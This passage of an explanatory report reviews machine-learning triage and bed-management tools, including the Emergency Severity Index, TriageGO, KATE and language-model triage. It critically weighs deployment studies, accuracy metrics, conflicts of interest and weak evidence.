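# Machine learning in emergency triage and intensive-care bed management: what deployments have shown

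## How hospitals sort emergency patients and what the models predict

Emergency triage means sorting patients by urgency as they arrive at hospital, so that those who cannot safely wait are seen first. Bed management means deciding which patient goes to which bed and when. Nurses and doctors have long done both by judgement, helped by short checklists and scores. Over the past decade, hospitals have begun to add machine-learning models. These are trained on past patients' records to find which combinations of age, vital signs, test results and notes came before an outcome such as admission, intensive care or death. They then estimate the probability of that outcome from a new patient's record.

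### From the front door to discharge

When a 72-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with fever and breathlessness, a triage nurse sees her within minutes. The nurse asks what is wrong, measures her vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen) and gives her a triage level, usually from 1 for the most urgent to 5 for the least. A model can recommend this level. It can also estimate how likely she is to need an inpatient bed, hours before a doctor decides whether to admit her. She then waits until a clinician examines her, orders tests and starts treatment. The model can update its estimate as results arrive.

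If the clinician decides to admit her, bed managers have to find her a bed. Forecasts of how many patients will need beds and how many will leave can help them plan. If no bed is free, she boards, meaning she stays in the emergency department as an admitted patient. *A Potentially Harmful ED Delay That Has Been Widely Overlooked* (2026), from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes the wait for a bed from the wait for an inpatient team to take over a patient's care. The two delays are easy to confuse, but the team can take over while the patient is still in the emergency department.

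On the ward, software can recalculate a patient's risk each time a nurse enters new measurements. A deterioration alert goes off when the predicted risk of death, cardiac arrest or transfer to an intensive-care unit (ICU) crosses a set level. The alert may bring a rapid response team, whose members have critical-care skills and treat patients who are getting worse outside the ICU. If the patient does get worse, doctors must decide where to treat her. An ICU typically has one nurse for every one or two patients, continuous monitoring, ventilators that take over breathing, and drug infusions that support blood pressure. A step-down or intermediate-care unit offers closer monitoring and more nursing than a ward, and often breathing support through a mask, but usually does not take patients who need full intensive-care support. Models can estimate who will need intensive care and, later, who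 can leave it without having to return. They can also predict the patient's discharge date, which helps staff estimate when her bed will be free for someone else.

### How a nurse assigns a level

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale that two emergency physicians devised in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes the current fifth version and lists four decisions that the nurse makes in order.

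- **A.** Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing, emergency drugs or rapid fluids? If so, the level is 1.
- **B.** Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused or drowsy, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- **C.** How many kinds of resource will the patient need before doctors can decide where they go next? None gives level 5, one gives level 4, and two or more give level 3.
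- **D.** Are the vital signs outside safe limits? For an adult these are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

The nurse counts resources by type, so three different blood tests are one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray are two. Tablets, crutches and a tetanus jab do not count. The woman with the fever is awake and does not need immediate life-saving treatment, so she might pass A and B. Blood tests, an X-ray and intravenous antibiotics would then put her at level 3. But she is breathing 24 times a minute, so the nurse may well move her up to level 2 at D.

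The Canadian, Australasian and Manchester scales set a maximum wait for each level, but the ESI does not. According to the ESI handbook, a level should reflect the patient's current risk rather than conditions in the department. Nurses in crowded departments had been assigning levels based on the number of free beds, and the Emergency Nurses Association removed wording from decision B partly to stop this.

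The triage level is not a forecast of admission either. A patient unconscious from low blood sugar is level 1 but may go home the same day after an injection of dextrose. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors at six New York hospitals admitted 64.8% of level-1 patients, 38.6% of level-2 patients, 16.0% of level-3 patients, and less than 2% of patients at each of levels 4 and 5. Predicting admission is therefore a different task from recommending a triage level, even when the models for each run on the same data at the same desk.

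### How well nurses sort patients without a model

The largest count of triage errors comes from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 emergency departments. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020. Because there was no agreed standard for the correct triage level, five physicians and three nurses defined one based on what happened to patients after triage. A level-3 patient who later received a critical treatment counted as under-triaged, meaning assigned too low an urgency. A patient at level 2 or 3 who used fewer than two resources counted as over-triaged. Clinicians who checked 200 records without knowing the computed classification agreed with it 96% of the time.

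By that standard, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. Of the patients who turned out to need a critical treatment, 65.9% had been assigned level 1 or 2. The rest included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs but were assigned level 4, and patients in septic shock assigned level 3. Under-triage rates differed threefold between hospitals, and Black patients were at higher risk of both errors.

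The total, about a third of all visits, was judged in hindsight, so it does not mean that a third of nurses' decisions were careless. A patient who arrives calm and collapses two hours later counts as under-triaged, while one whose alarming symptoms prove harmless counts as over-triaged, even though caution may have been right on arrival. Sax and colleagues classed only a third of the under-triage as meaningful, or roughly 1% of all visits. They studied version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index, which version 5 has since replaced.

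The ESI also does not rank patients within level 3, a weakness that may matter more for machine learning. Nurses put 61.4% of the Kaiser patients at that level. ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, reports that the usual share is 50 to 70% and that these patients have the least certain course and face long waits.

Other estimates of human accuracy are somewhat higher. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled the published studies and found that the ESI identified 81.5% of patients who went to intensive care. Most of the 27 studies came from single academic hospitals, results ranged from 55% to 100%, and admission to intensive care is a different target from Kaiser's list of critical treatments. Triage is less accurate for children. MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?*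 reports that nurses in a northern California system correctly triaged 34.1% of more than a million visits, over-triaged 58.5% and under-triaged 7.4%.

The evidence so far suggests that triage errors mostly delay patients by minutes. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) followed up on the Kaiser visits in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*. They estimated that under-triaged high-acuity patients waited 8 minutes longer for care than correctly triaged ones, while over-triaged low-acuity patients waited 3 minutes longer and spent 42 minutes more in the department. Some patients had longer delays than these averages. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,929 patients with one of three time-critical conditions, 36.7% of whom nurses had under-triaged.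 Under-triaged patients with a tear in the aorta had a scan ordered 8.9 minutes later and left for definitive care 64 minutes later. Under-triage made almost no difference for patients with a major heart attack, probably because nurses in all 21 departments follow a protocol for rapid heart tracings. Half of these patients had a tracing ordered within five minutes, whatever their triage level, so a model aimed at them would have had little to improve.

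### How common boarding is, and how harmful

Many admitted patients wait hours for a bed. *Wait times for emergency hospitalization keep getting higher*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, describes an analysis of 46 million admissions through emergency departments at 1,500 US hospitals from 2017 to September 2024. In the last three years of that period, the wait reached four hours, the limit set by national hospital standards, for more than 25% of admitted patients in the quieter months and close to 35% in winter. By 2024, nearly 5% waited a full day in the peak winter months.

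*Hospitals Are So Crowded Patients Spend 24 Hours in the E.R. Hallways*, a Wall Street Journal article (Loftus, 2026), cites data from the consulting firm Vizient that put the median wait for a bed at five hours between April and June 2026, up 25% in a year. At 56 hospitals studied between June 2024 and May 2025, 53.6% of patients admitted to general medicine boarded for at least four hours, and 17.3% went that long without an inpatient team taking over, according to Penn LDI. National data will improve from January 2027, when hospitals' record systems start sending emergency department timings to the federal government. Reporting becomes compulsory a year later, according to *Waiting for a bed, but not for care* from the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, which describes the change.

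It is hard to establish whether boarding causes deaths. Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026), in *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding*, followed 49,034 medical admissions at three English departments. Each additional four hours of boarding was associated with 8.4% higher odds of death within 30 days and 8.6 more hours in hospital after boarding. In a typical 25-bed department, five more boarders were associated with a 7.9-minute slower response to Category 2 ambulance calls, the second most urgent class. Boarders are also not always stable. Dodge and Patel summarise a study of 173,168 patients who boarded for 4 to 48 hours in one American system. Of these, 3.6% needed a move to intermediate or intensive care within 48 hours of the admission order, and 45% of those moves came while the patient was still in the emergency department.

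All of this evidence is observational. Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies in *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality* and called the link between boarding and death still contentious. Pooled mortality was 10.2% for patients who hardly boarded, 4.8% at four hours and 21.8% at twelve hours, but the twelve-hour figure fell to 3.9% when they excluded a single study. One plausible reason for the odd pattern is that staff move the sickest patients out of the emergency department first, which makes fast admission look dangerous. Findings also conflict for patients bound for intensive care. *Impact of emergency department-to-intensive care unit transfer time on in-hospital mortality* cites several studies in which delay was associated with more deaths and others that found no difference, especially where the emergency department gave good early treatment. There is still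 a strong case for shortening boarding, because boarding ties up staff and space that new arrivals need, but it would be rash to estimate how many deaths a model prevents from the boarding time it saves.

### Reading a model's accuracy

Developers describe their models with measures such as sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value (PPV). Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a department and 20 are critically ill. A model estimates each patient's risk and flags everyone above a chosen threshold. Its sensitivity, the share of critically ill patients it flags, is 80%, so it finds 16 and misses 4. Its specificity, the share of the other 980 patients it leaves unflagged, is 90%, so it raises 98 false alarms. Its PPV, the share of flags that are correct, is 16 out of 114, or 14%.

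The low PPV follows from how rare critical illness is. Nover and colleagues tested a model that predicts admission from triage data, and at a threshold of 30% risk its specificity works out at about 89%, almost the same as in the example. Its PPV was 60.6%, because roughly one patient in five was admitted, against one in fifty critically ill here. Nurses face the same arithmetic. If levels 1 and 2 count as a flag, the Kaiser nurses' sensitivity was 65.9% and their specificity 83.4%, and with about 963,000 visits at those levels the PPV comes to around 11%. (Sax and colleagues print a value of 3.3, which does not fit their other counts.)

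Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The same imaginary model might behave like this:

| Threshold | Critically ill patients found | Missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 245 | 7% |
| Middle | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| High | 10 | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Reducing under-triage can sharply increase over-triage. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit* describes a test, on stored Norwegian records, of a Swedish model for sorting injured patients before they reach hospital. One threshold gave 5.0% under-triage and 61.0% over-triage, while another gave 16.8% under-triage and 35.0% over-triage. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed injury does and how many needless trauma calls the hospitals can absorb, and the model includes neither figure.

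Papers most often report the AUROC first. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and it gives the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human triage can be scored the same way. In *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System*, Gräff, Berger and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from Bonn and found that nurses' triage levels predicted admission to intensive care with a yearly AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86. A new model therefore has to beat roughly that score rather than chance.

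All three rows of the table describe one model with an AUROC of about 0.92, but the staff's workload would be quite different in each. AUROC is calculated without setting an alarm threshold, so it doesn't show how many patients will set off an alarm or how many beds those alarms would claim. Much of a high score can also come from easy comparisons, such as ranking septic shock above a sprained ankle, whereas staff with one free bed must choose between two patients who are both plainly ill. The New York admission model had an AUROC of 0.894, yet about four in ten of its flags at the 30% threshold were wrong. If the hospital had held a bed for each flagged patient, many beds would have stood empty for people who went home while boarders waited, a danger that Nover and colleagues raise themselves.

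Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten has the outcome. If every predicted risk were doubled, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a bed manager who added up the risks of 100 such patients would prepare 20 beds when about 10 would be enough. Any fixed threshold would also flag more people than its designers intended.

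### Risk is not benefit

Even a perfectly calibrated risk does not settle who should have a bed. It describes what will probably happen to a patient. The allocation question is how much the bed would change that, which for intensive care and survival is a difference between two risks:

benefit = risk of death on the ward − risk of death in intensive care

A man with advanced cancer might have a 70% risk of dying on the ward and a 68% risk in intensive care, while a woman with pneumonia might have risks of 20% and 8%. A model that ranks patients by risk would put him first, even though intensive care would reduce his risk by only 2 percentage points and hers by 12.

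The benefit of care is hard to learn from hospital records, because they show what happened to each patient under the care given but not what would have happened under different care. Records can also make patients who benefit greatly from treatment look low-risk. A patient with low blood sugar who received dextrose and went home is recorded as having survived without needing a bed. A model trained on deaths or admissions may therefore rate the next such patient as low-risk, although few people in the department gain more from being seen at once. Estimating benefit requires either a trial that assigns similar patients to different care or a comparison of past patients that relies on strong assumptions about why doctors made their choices. Doctors deciding on an intensive-care bed also have to consider what the patient would want, including whether the patient would accept weeks on a ventilator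 for a small chance of going home.

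## Software that recommends a triage level to the nurse

Nurses using the ESI place many patients at level 3, and researchers at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore built a tool to separate these patients by risk. Its developers Hinson and Levin (2023) write that their hospital replaced the ESI with it in 2017. Radiometer, a subsidiary of the medical-technology group Danaher, now sells the tool under licence as TriageGO.

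### From arrival data to a recommended level

The nurse starts as usual, by recording the patient's age and sex, how she arrived, her main complaint and her vital signs. When the nurse moves to the next screen, the software adds any active medical problems from the patient's record and estimates three risks. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, define them as follows:

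- **Critical care:** death in hospital or admission to intensive care.
- **Emergency surgery:** an operation in an operating room within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes after the emergency department.
- **Admission:** a stay in the hospital for any reason.

Each estimate comes from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. Developers train the models on what happened to past patients, so their estimates also reflect local habits, such as how readily a hospital's doctors use intensive care.

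Developers build a separate model for each hospital because the same fact about a patient can mean different things in different places. *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017), an early account of the Johns Hopkins tool, gives the example of arrival by ambulance. Patients who came by ambulance to Howard County General Hospital, a community hospital in Maryland, were usually quite sick. Those who came by ambulance to Johns Hopkins Hospital might not be very sick and might have used it simply as a ride, for example to get food at the emergency department.

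The software then turns the risks into a level. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold. Otherwise it uses the risk of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the models gave the 72-year-old woman with fever and breathlessness a 6% risk of critical care, a 1% risk of emergency surgery and a 55% risk of admission. She would be level 2 if the critical-care threshold were 5%, but probably level 3 if it were 8%. A hospital can therefore change how many patients the software puts at each level by adjusting the thresholds, without changing the models.

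Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level and a short explanation in plain language. The explanation is based on Shapley values, which give each fact entered a share of the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average patient's. For the woman with the fever, it might list her age and her breathing rate of 24 as the main reasons. These facts influenced the model's estimate but are not necessarily causing her illness.

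The nurse can accept the recommended level or enter another, but the choice is often restricted. According to Hinson, quoted by Brooks in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, most hospitals using the tool let nurses move only one level up or down from the recommendation. Under that rule, a nurse who thinks a patient belongs at level 2 cannot enter it if the software recommends level 4. The limit guards against careless overrides, but it also prevents nurses from fully correcting the software's largest mistakes.

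### Results in three emergency departments

The main study of TriageGO took place in three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven Health System in Connecticut. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits.

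| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Patients at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients placed at level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Emergency-surgery patients placed at level 1 or 2 | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Time from arrival to first care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
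| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Before the tool was introduced, nurses assigned level 1 or 2, the most urgent levels, to 788 of every 1,000 patients who went on to die in hospital or enter intensive care. Afterwards, they assigned those levels to 831 of every 1,000. The number missed, meaning those placed at level 3 or lower, fell by about a fifth, from 212 to 169.

If under-triage delayed patients in Connecticut about as long as it did at Kaiser Permanente, an average of 8 minutes, most of the 43 patients gained only minutes, though a patient with a torn aorta could have gained much more.

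Nurses found more critical-care patients while placing a smaller share of all arrivals at levels 1 and 2. This is the study's best evidence that sorting improved, rather than nurses simply assigning urgent levels more often. More older patients moved to more urgent levels, and more younger patients moved to less urgent ones. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a reposted news article that quotes the study at length, reports that shortness of breath became more common among patients at the urgent levels and chest pain became more common among those at levels 4 and 5.

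Taylor and colleagues detected no gain for patients who needed emergency surgery, even though one of the tool's three models predicts that outcome. About 600 of every 1,000 such patients were triaged below level 2 both before and after the tool was introduced. Some of these lower triage levels may be harmless, because a person with appendicitis can arrive with normal vital signs and need an operation ten hours later without needing a doctor in the first ten minutes. But the tool's benefit for critical-care patients cannot be assumed to extend to everyone with an urgent problem.

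The largest change in the table is the growth of levels 4 and 5. Departments often treat these patients in a fast track, a separate area where they may not need a bed, so moving people there can speed up their care and free beds for others. It can also send a sick patient to the fast track by mistake. Hinson and Levin report that Johns Hopkins made greater use of these levels without added risk or longer stays for the patients in them, but they developed the software and are reporting on their own hospital.

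### When nurses disagree with the recommendation

At Johns Hopkins, nurses accepted the recommended level 85% of the time in the tool's first year and recorded a reason when they did not. The software has no information about how a patient looks, and Sophia Henry, who coordinated adult triage there, described patients whom it rated a solid level 4 but who looked sicker to an experienced nurse.

Taylor and colleagues grouped the Connecticut nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. According to a quotation in Jikguard's article, nurses with high agreement generally outperformed the software alone, while those with low agreement did worse than it on every measure. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would do exactly as well as the software, so the high-agreement group can only have done better through the cases in which its members disagreed, and they seem to have chosen those cases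 well. The low-agreement nurses' overrides made the result worse on balance. The comparison therefore doesn't show that nurses in general should agree more often.

Nurses' skill could explain both patterns. Good nurses and a good model will often reach the same triage level independently, and the high-agreement group may have had better clinical judgement to begin with, a possibility acknowledged in the paper. To test whether the recommendation changes a nurse's performance, a hospital would have to show it for a randomly chosen subset of patients and compare the same nurse's decisions with and without it.

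### Whether the software caused the improvement

The pre–post study had no concurrent control departments, so anything else that changed when the tool arrived could have contributed to the result. The roll-out ran from May 2021 to April 2023, a turbulent period for hospitals. The first department's "before" period ran from late November 2020 to May 2021, during a pandemic winter when many people were avoiding hospitals. The last department's ran from October 2022 to April 2023. In both cases the "before" period was colder than the "after" period, and waits for hospital beds are generally longer in winter. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends could distort the results. After adjusting for the differences they could measure, they attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

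Visits also rose by 9.6%, excluding patients who left before a decision on their care. Levin and colleagues count this as a benefit because, in their view, faster care made room for more patients. But their model, in which a full department has a fixed amount of care time, accounts for only part of the increase. Cutting the stay from 311 minutes to 295.4 would make room for about 5.3% more visits. The other four percentage points need another explanation, such as demand returning after the pandemic.

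The extra visits could also have changed the mix of patients. The second period had 7,840 more visits than the first, and 12,366 more patients at levels 4 and 5. If every additional visitor had a minor problem, that would account for nearly two-thirds of the growth in those levels. The extra visits would not explain why the number of patients at level 3 fell by 4,478.

The size of some improvements is another reason for caution. Jikguard's article reports that high-acuity patients waited over two hours less before going to critical care. But nurses had already placed most critical-care patients at level 1 or 2 before the tool arrived, and the time to a first care area fell by only four minutes. Two hours is much more than a better triage level could plausibly save. A shortage of intensive-care beds that eased between the two periods would better explain the drop. The share of patients who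 left before a decision on their care also barely changed, from 2.3% to 2.2%, although more people would normally stay if waits were shorter.

The change in levels is the easiest result to credit to the software, because the nurse sees the recommendation when choosing a level. Fierce Healthcare's *Johns Hopkins' electronic triage tool boosts ER efficiency, saves bed hours* reports a similar change at Johns Hopkins, where level-3 assignments fell by 17% in the first year and assignments to levels 4 and 5 rose by 56%. Seeing the recommendation could plausibly have improved the detection of critical-care patients too. It is much less certain that the software shortened stays, because reordering a queue mostly changes who waits rather than the average wait. The saving would have to come from better use of the fast track. The Johns Hopkins team reported that the time from arrival to admission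 fell by about an hour, but that was also a comparison over time.

Industry funded the Connecticut study, and Hinson, a co-author, is entitled to royalties on the technology. Nobody followed the patients after they left the emergency department, so the study provides no evidence that the tool prevented deaths.

### The price at which the tool pays for itself

Levin and colleagues used the same three departments to estimate what a hospital could afford to pay for the software. Danaher funded their evaluation. Levin and Hinson work for a Danaher subsidiary and stand to receive royalties, and two other authors worked for Danaher companies. The calculation is simple enough to check, and the result depends almost entirely on what one more patient costs the hospital.

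Before the roll-out, an average visit brought in $1,698 and cost $1,600. Hospital managers may regard most of that cost as fixed, because the building, the equipment and the nurses on duty cost the same whether or not another patient arrives. On this view, an extra visit adds only the cost of supplies and drugs, which is 20% of the total, or $320, so the hospital keeps about $1,378. Public-policy analysts usually count the full average cost of each visit, which leaves the hospital $98.

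If the tool makes a full department 5% more efficient, the department sees 105 patients instead of 100. The gain from the 5 extra visits has to cover the software's fee for all 105. A gain of $1,378 per extra visit works out to about $66 per patient, and a gain of $98 to just under $5. Levin and colleagues give break-even prices of $66.02 and $4.69.

| Department | Cost of an extra visit | Break-even price per visit |
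|---|---|---|
| Full, with patients waiting to fill any space | Supplies and drugs only | $66.02 |
| Full, with patients waiting to fill any space | Full average cost | $4.69 |
| Not full, so no extra visits | Savings on overtime and agency staff | $8.00 |

In a department that isn't full, faster care brings no new revenue. The hospital saves money only if managers cut overtime and agency shifts by 5%. If they don't, or if analysts use the average-cost method, the break-even price is zero.

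Levin and colleagues estimate that the three departments' combined margin rose by $12.6 million from one 180-day period to the other using the managers' method, and by $0.9 million using the policy method. In both estimates, they attribute all 7,795 extra visits to the tool, including those that its effect on length of stay cannot explain. The $66 price also depends on existing staff being able to absorb the extra patients, and it excludes what happens when some of them need an inpatient bed. A hospital whose emergency department is full of admitted patients waiting for beds may not be able to see 5% more patients, even if nurses triage them faster.

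### KATE, which speaks up only when it disagrees

KATE, made by the Californian company Mednition, shows an alert only after the nurse has chosen an ESI level, and only if the software's level differs. Nurses therefore decide for themselves before seeing the software's recommendation.

TriageGO is trained on what happened to patients, while KATE is trained to reproduce the level an expert would assign under the ESI rules. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, started with 166,175 records from two hospitals, including the nurses' free-text notes. They knew that many of the nurses' levels were wrong, so an expert nurse and two emergency physicians reviewed 19,652 records on which an early version of the model disagreed with the nurse. The reviewers changed the level in 59% of these records and agreed with the nurse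 in the other 41%, which gives some idea of how often alerts from that early version would have questioned a correct decision.

For the final test, clinicians agreed on the right triage level for 729 stored records. KATE matched their answer on 75.9% of them, compared with 59.8% for the nurses who had seen the patients. At the boundary between levels 2 and 3, where a mistake is most dangerous, KATE was right 80% of the time and the nurses 41.4%. Individual study clinicians matched the group's final answer on only 75.3% of records, so the accuracy figures reflect considerable disagreement among experts. The same clinical team also corrected the training labels, which gave KATE an advantage over the nurses. Mednition paid for the study and employed or contracted nearly all its authors.

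The most detailed accounts of KATE in live use come from UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts, which introduced it in February 2023. Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program* reports that triage accuracy rose from 55% to 65%, and TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* later put it at 65 to 70%. Both articles rely on Ken Shanahan, the hospital's senior director of emergency medicine, and neither explains who judged the correct level. If the hospital counted a level as correct when it matched KATE's, accuracy would rise whenever nurses accepted an alert, even if the alert was wrong. The hospital also updated its use of the ESI around the same time.

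Some of KATE's benefits need no sophisticated prediction. If a nurse swaps the heart rate and the breathing rate, a heart rate of 18 sets off an alert and the nurse corrects the record. The software can also find a condition that the patient didn't mention, such as a weakened immune system in someone with a fever. And it discourages nurses from giving patients a less urgent level than they warrant. Nurses at UMass had sometimes done this, with good intentions, to get patients into the fast area, which then filled up with people who needed hours of care. Shanahan says this no longer happens.

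Nurses feared that managers would use the alerts to punish mistakes, and the hospital negotiated with their union before the launch. It agreed that nurses would make the final decision and would not get into trouble for overriding the software. TechTarget reports that one nurse rejected an alert in the first weeks and saw the patient have a seizure about 20 minutes later. Stories like this win over staff, but nobody collects the stories in which a nurse was right to override the alert.

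The hospital group has since extended KATE to seven emergency departments. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* reports fewer patients leaving unseen and fewer triage-related safety reports than the year before, but other improvement projects were under way in the same period and there was no control group. An internal review of past cases also found that KATE could have flagged patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, an hour earlier than usual practice, but this does not show that patients got antibiotics sooner. More than 20 health systems use KATE, according to Brooks, which is evidence of demand but does not show that the software improves care.

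### A comparison in Istanbul with results too good to trust

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much larger benefits than any of these. It compared Infermedica, a Polish symptom-assessment system, with the ESI and the Manchester scale at a public hospital in Istanbul. Nurses triaged 6,000 adults with each method over 23 days in the autumn of 2024. Average waits to see a doctor were 14.95 minutes with Infermedica, 25.06 with the ESI and 34.94 with the Manchester scale. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester scale.

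These results would be the strongest in the field if they were sound, but the paper describes the study as both randomised and observational, and the groups don't look randomly assigned. Boğa classed 9.9% of the Infermedica patients and 20.0% of the Manchester patients as "poor risk", based on vital signs and symptoms at arrival, which should not depend on the triage method. Sicker patients would have died more often under either system.

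The reported deaths are hard to believe in any case. The study excluded patients with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for life-saving treatment, yet an estimate as precise as Boğa's would require at least 400 deaths in the emergency department among the 12,000 patients in those two groups. The table of medical errors lists 57, 130 and 162 errors per 6,000 patients, but reviewers read only 300 charts from each group. The actual counts must have been about 3, 7 and 8, and chance could easily produce differences that small. Satisfaction scores all fell between 8 and 10 with Infermedica and between 6 and 8 with the Manchester scale, which is oddly neat for a survey of thousands of people. The ethics committee approved the study seven months after data collection ended. The study should carry very little weight until another hospital repeats it.

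### How far the wider research goes

Other hospitals are using triage software but have not published its effects on patients. For example, nine emergency departments in Shanghai were piloting the same system in 2025, but *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed their nurses about willingness to use it. A hospital may not need machine learning to get a comparable result. Healthcare Innovation's *Study: Triage Protocol Shows Promise in Easing ED Overcrowding* describes a simple rule, derived from data, for choosing patients who can safely receive care in a chair instead of a bed. The rule cut the length of stay by 11 minutes, compared with the 15.6 minutes that Taylor and colleagues attribute to TriageGO.

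In the systematic review *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (October 2026), Ashour, Sami and colleagues gathered 27 studies of AI and remote triage, but only four were similar enough to combine. The models in those four studies predicted critical illness in adults with a pooled AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.740 to 0.797 for conventional triage in the same studies. All four date from 2018 to 2021 and measured how well the models ranked patients, not what happened when nurses used them. The reviewers assessed the quality of 14 prediction-model studies and rated one at low risk of bias.

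In their review, Ashour and colleagues also project that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. They calculated these numbers, which readers could easily mistake for observed results, by applying models' published sensitivity and specificity to a hypothetical group of patients, with assumptions about how many were critically ill. They also assumed that staff act on every flag, whereas nurses at Johns Hopkins overrode about one recommendation in seven.

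There is much less evidence from live use. The Connecticut study by Taylor and colleagues is not among the 27. The review includes a multi-hospital before-and-after study led by Hinson, which the reviewers rated at serious risk of bias because it had no control group and other things could have changed over time. The only randomised trial they found tested remote triage rather than a machine-learning model. Hospitals could run randomised trials of such software at little extra cost, because they usually introduce it one department at a time, as in Connecticut. They could choose the order at random, so that departments still waiting for the tool serve as controls for those that already have it.

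## Language models used for triage

Developers trained TriageGO and KATE on hospital records, each for a single job. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a large amount of general text and can attempt triage without further training. A hospital gives it the nurse's note and written instructions, called a prompt, and the model writes an answer.

### From a nurse's note to a triage level

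A prompt might set out the four ESI decisions and include the note for the 72-year-old woman, "fever 3 days, breathless, resp rate 24, looks grey". The model splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If prompted to reason first, the model may work through decisions A to D in writing before it ends with "level 2". With a different prompt, the same model could suggest a next step, such as a chest X-ray or a transfer to an urgent-care clinic.

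TriageGO takes a fixed list of facts and estimates three risks. A language model can use anything in the note, including a remark such as "looks grey", which TriageGO has no field for. But it can also be influenced by words that should not affect triage. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that a single stigmatising detail moved some high-risk patients down the queue. A language model may also overlook a vital sign or make a plausible but false statement (a hallucination).

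A language model can also assign different levels to the same note on different runs, because it usually picks its tokens partly at random. A random forest, by contrast, gives the same risks whenever it receives the same facts. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, ran a prompted model 20 times on each of 40 case descriptions. On average, 17 of the 20 runs gave the most common ESI level for that case. Chance could therefore affect whether a patient on the border between levels 2 and 3 has to wait.

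Setting a threshold is also harder with a language model. A hospital using TriageGO can lower a threshold to catch more sick patients, knowing how many more false alarms to expect. A language model that writes "level 3" has no comparable threshold to adjust. Staff can ask it how confident it is, but the answer is often wrong. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, found that most models were overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers ranged from 10 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. At the upper end, a model might state 90% confidence and be right about 55% of the time. Even if the stated confidence were accurate, it would estimate the chance that the triage level is correct, not the patient's risk of dying.

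### Looking up guidelines and past cases

Retrieval-augmented generation can make the answers more reliable by giving the model relevant documents along with the note. Software searches a store of texts, such as guidelines, for the passages most relevant to the new case and adds them to the prompt. The hospital can update the guidelines without retraining the model.

Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested a language model for triage at Princess Margaret Hospital in Hong Kong, which uses a five-level scale similar to the ESI. Their software retrieved sections of the Hong Kong triage guidelines and similar cases from 3,000 of the hospital's 2024 visits for the model, DeepSeek-V3, which its developer has since replaced. They tested it on records of 236 visits from 2023. Two senior nurses had independently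 judged the right level for each patient, using only what was known on arrival, and a third nurse settled disagreements.

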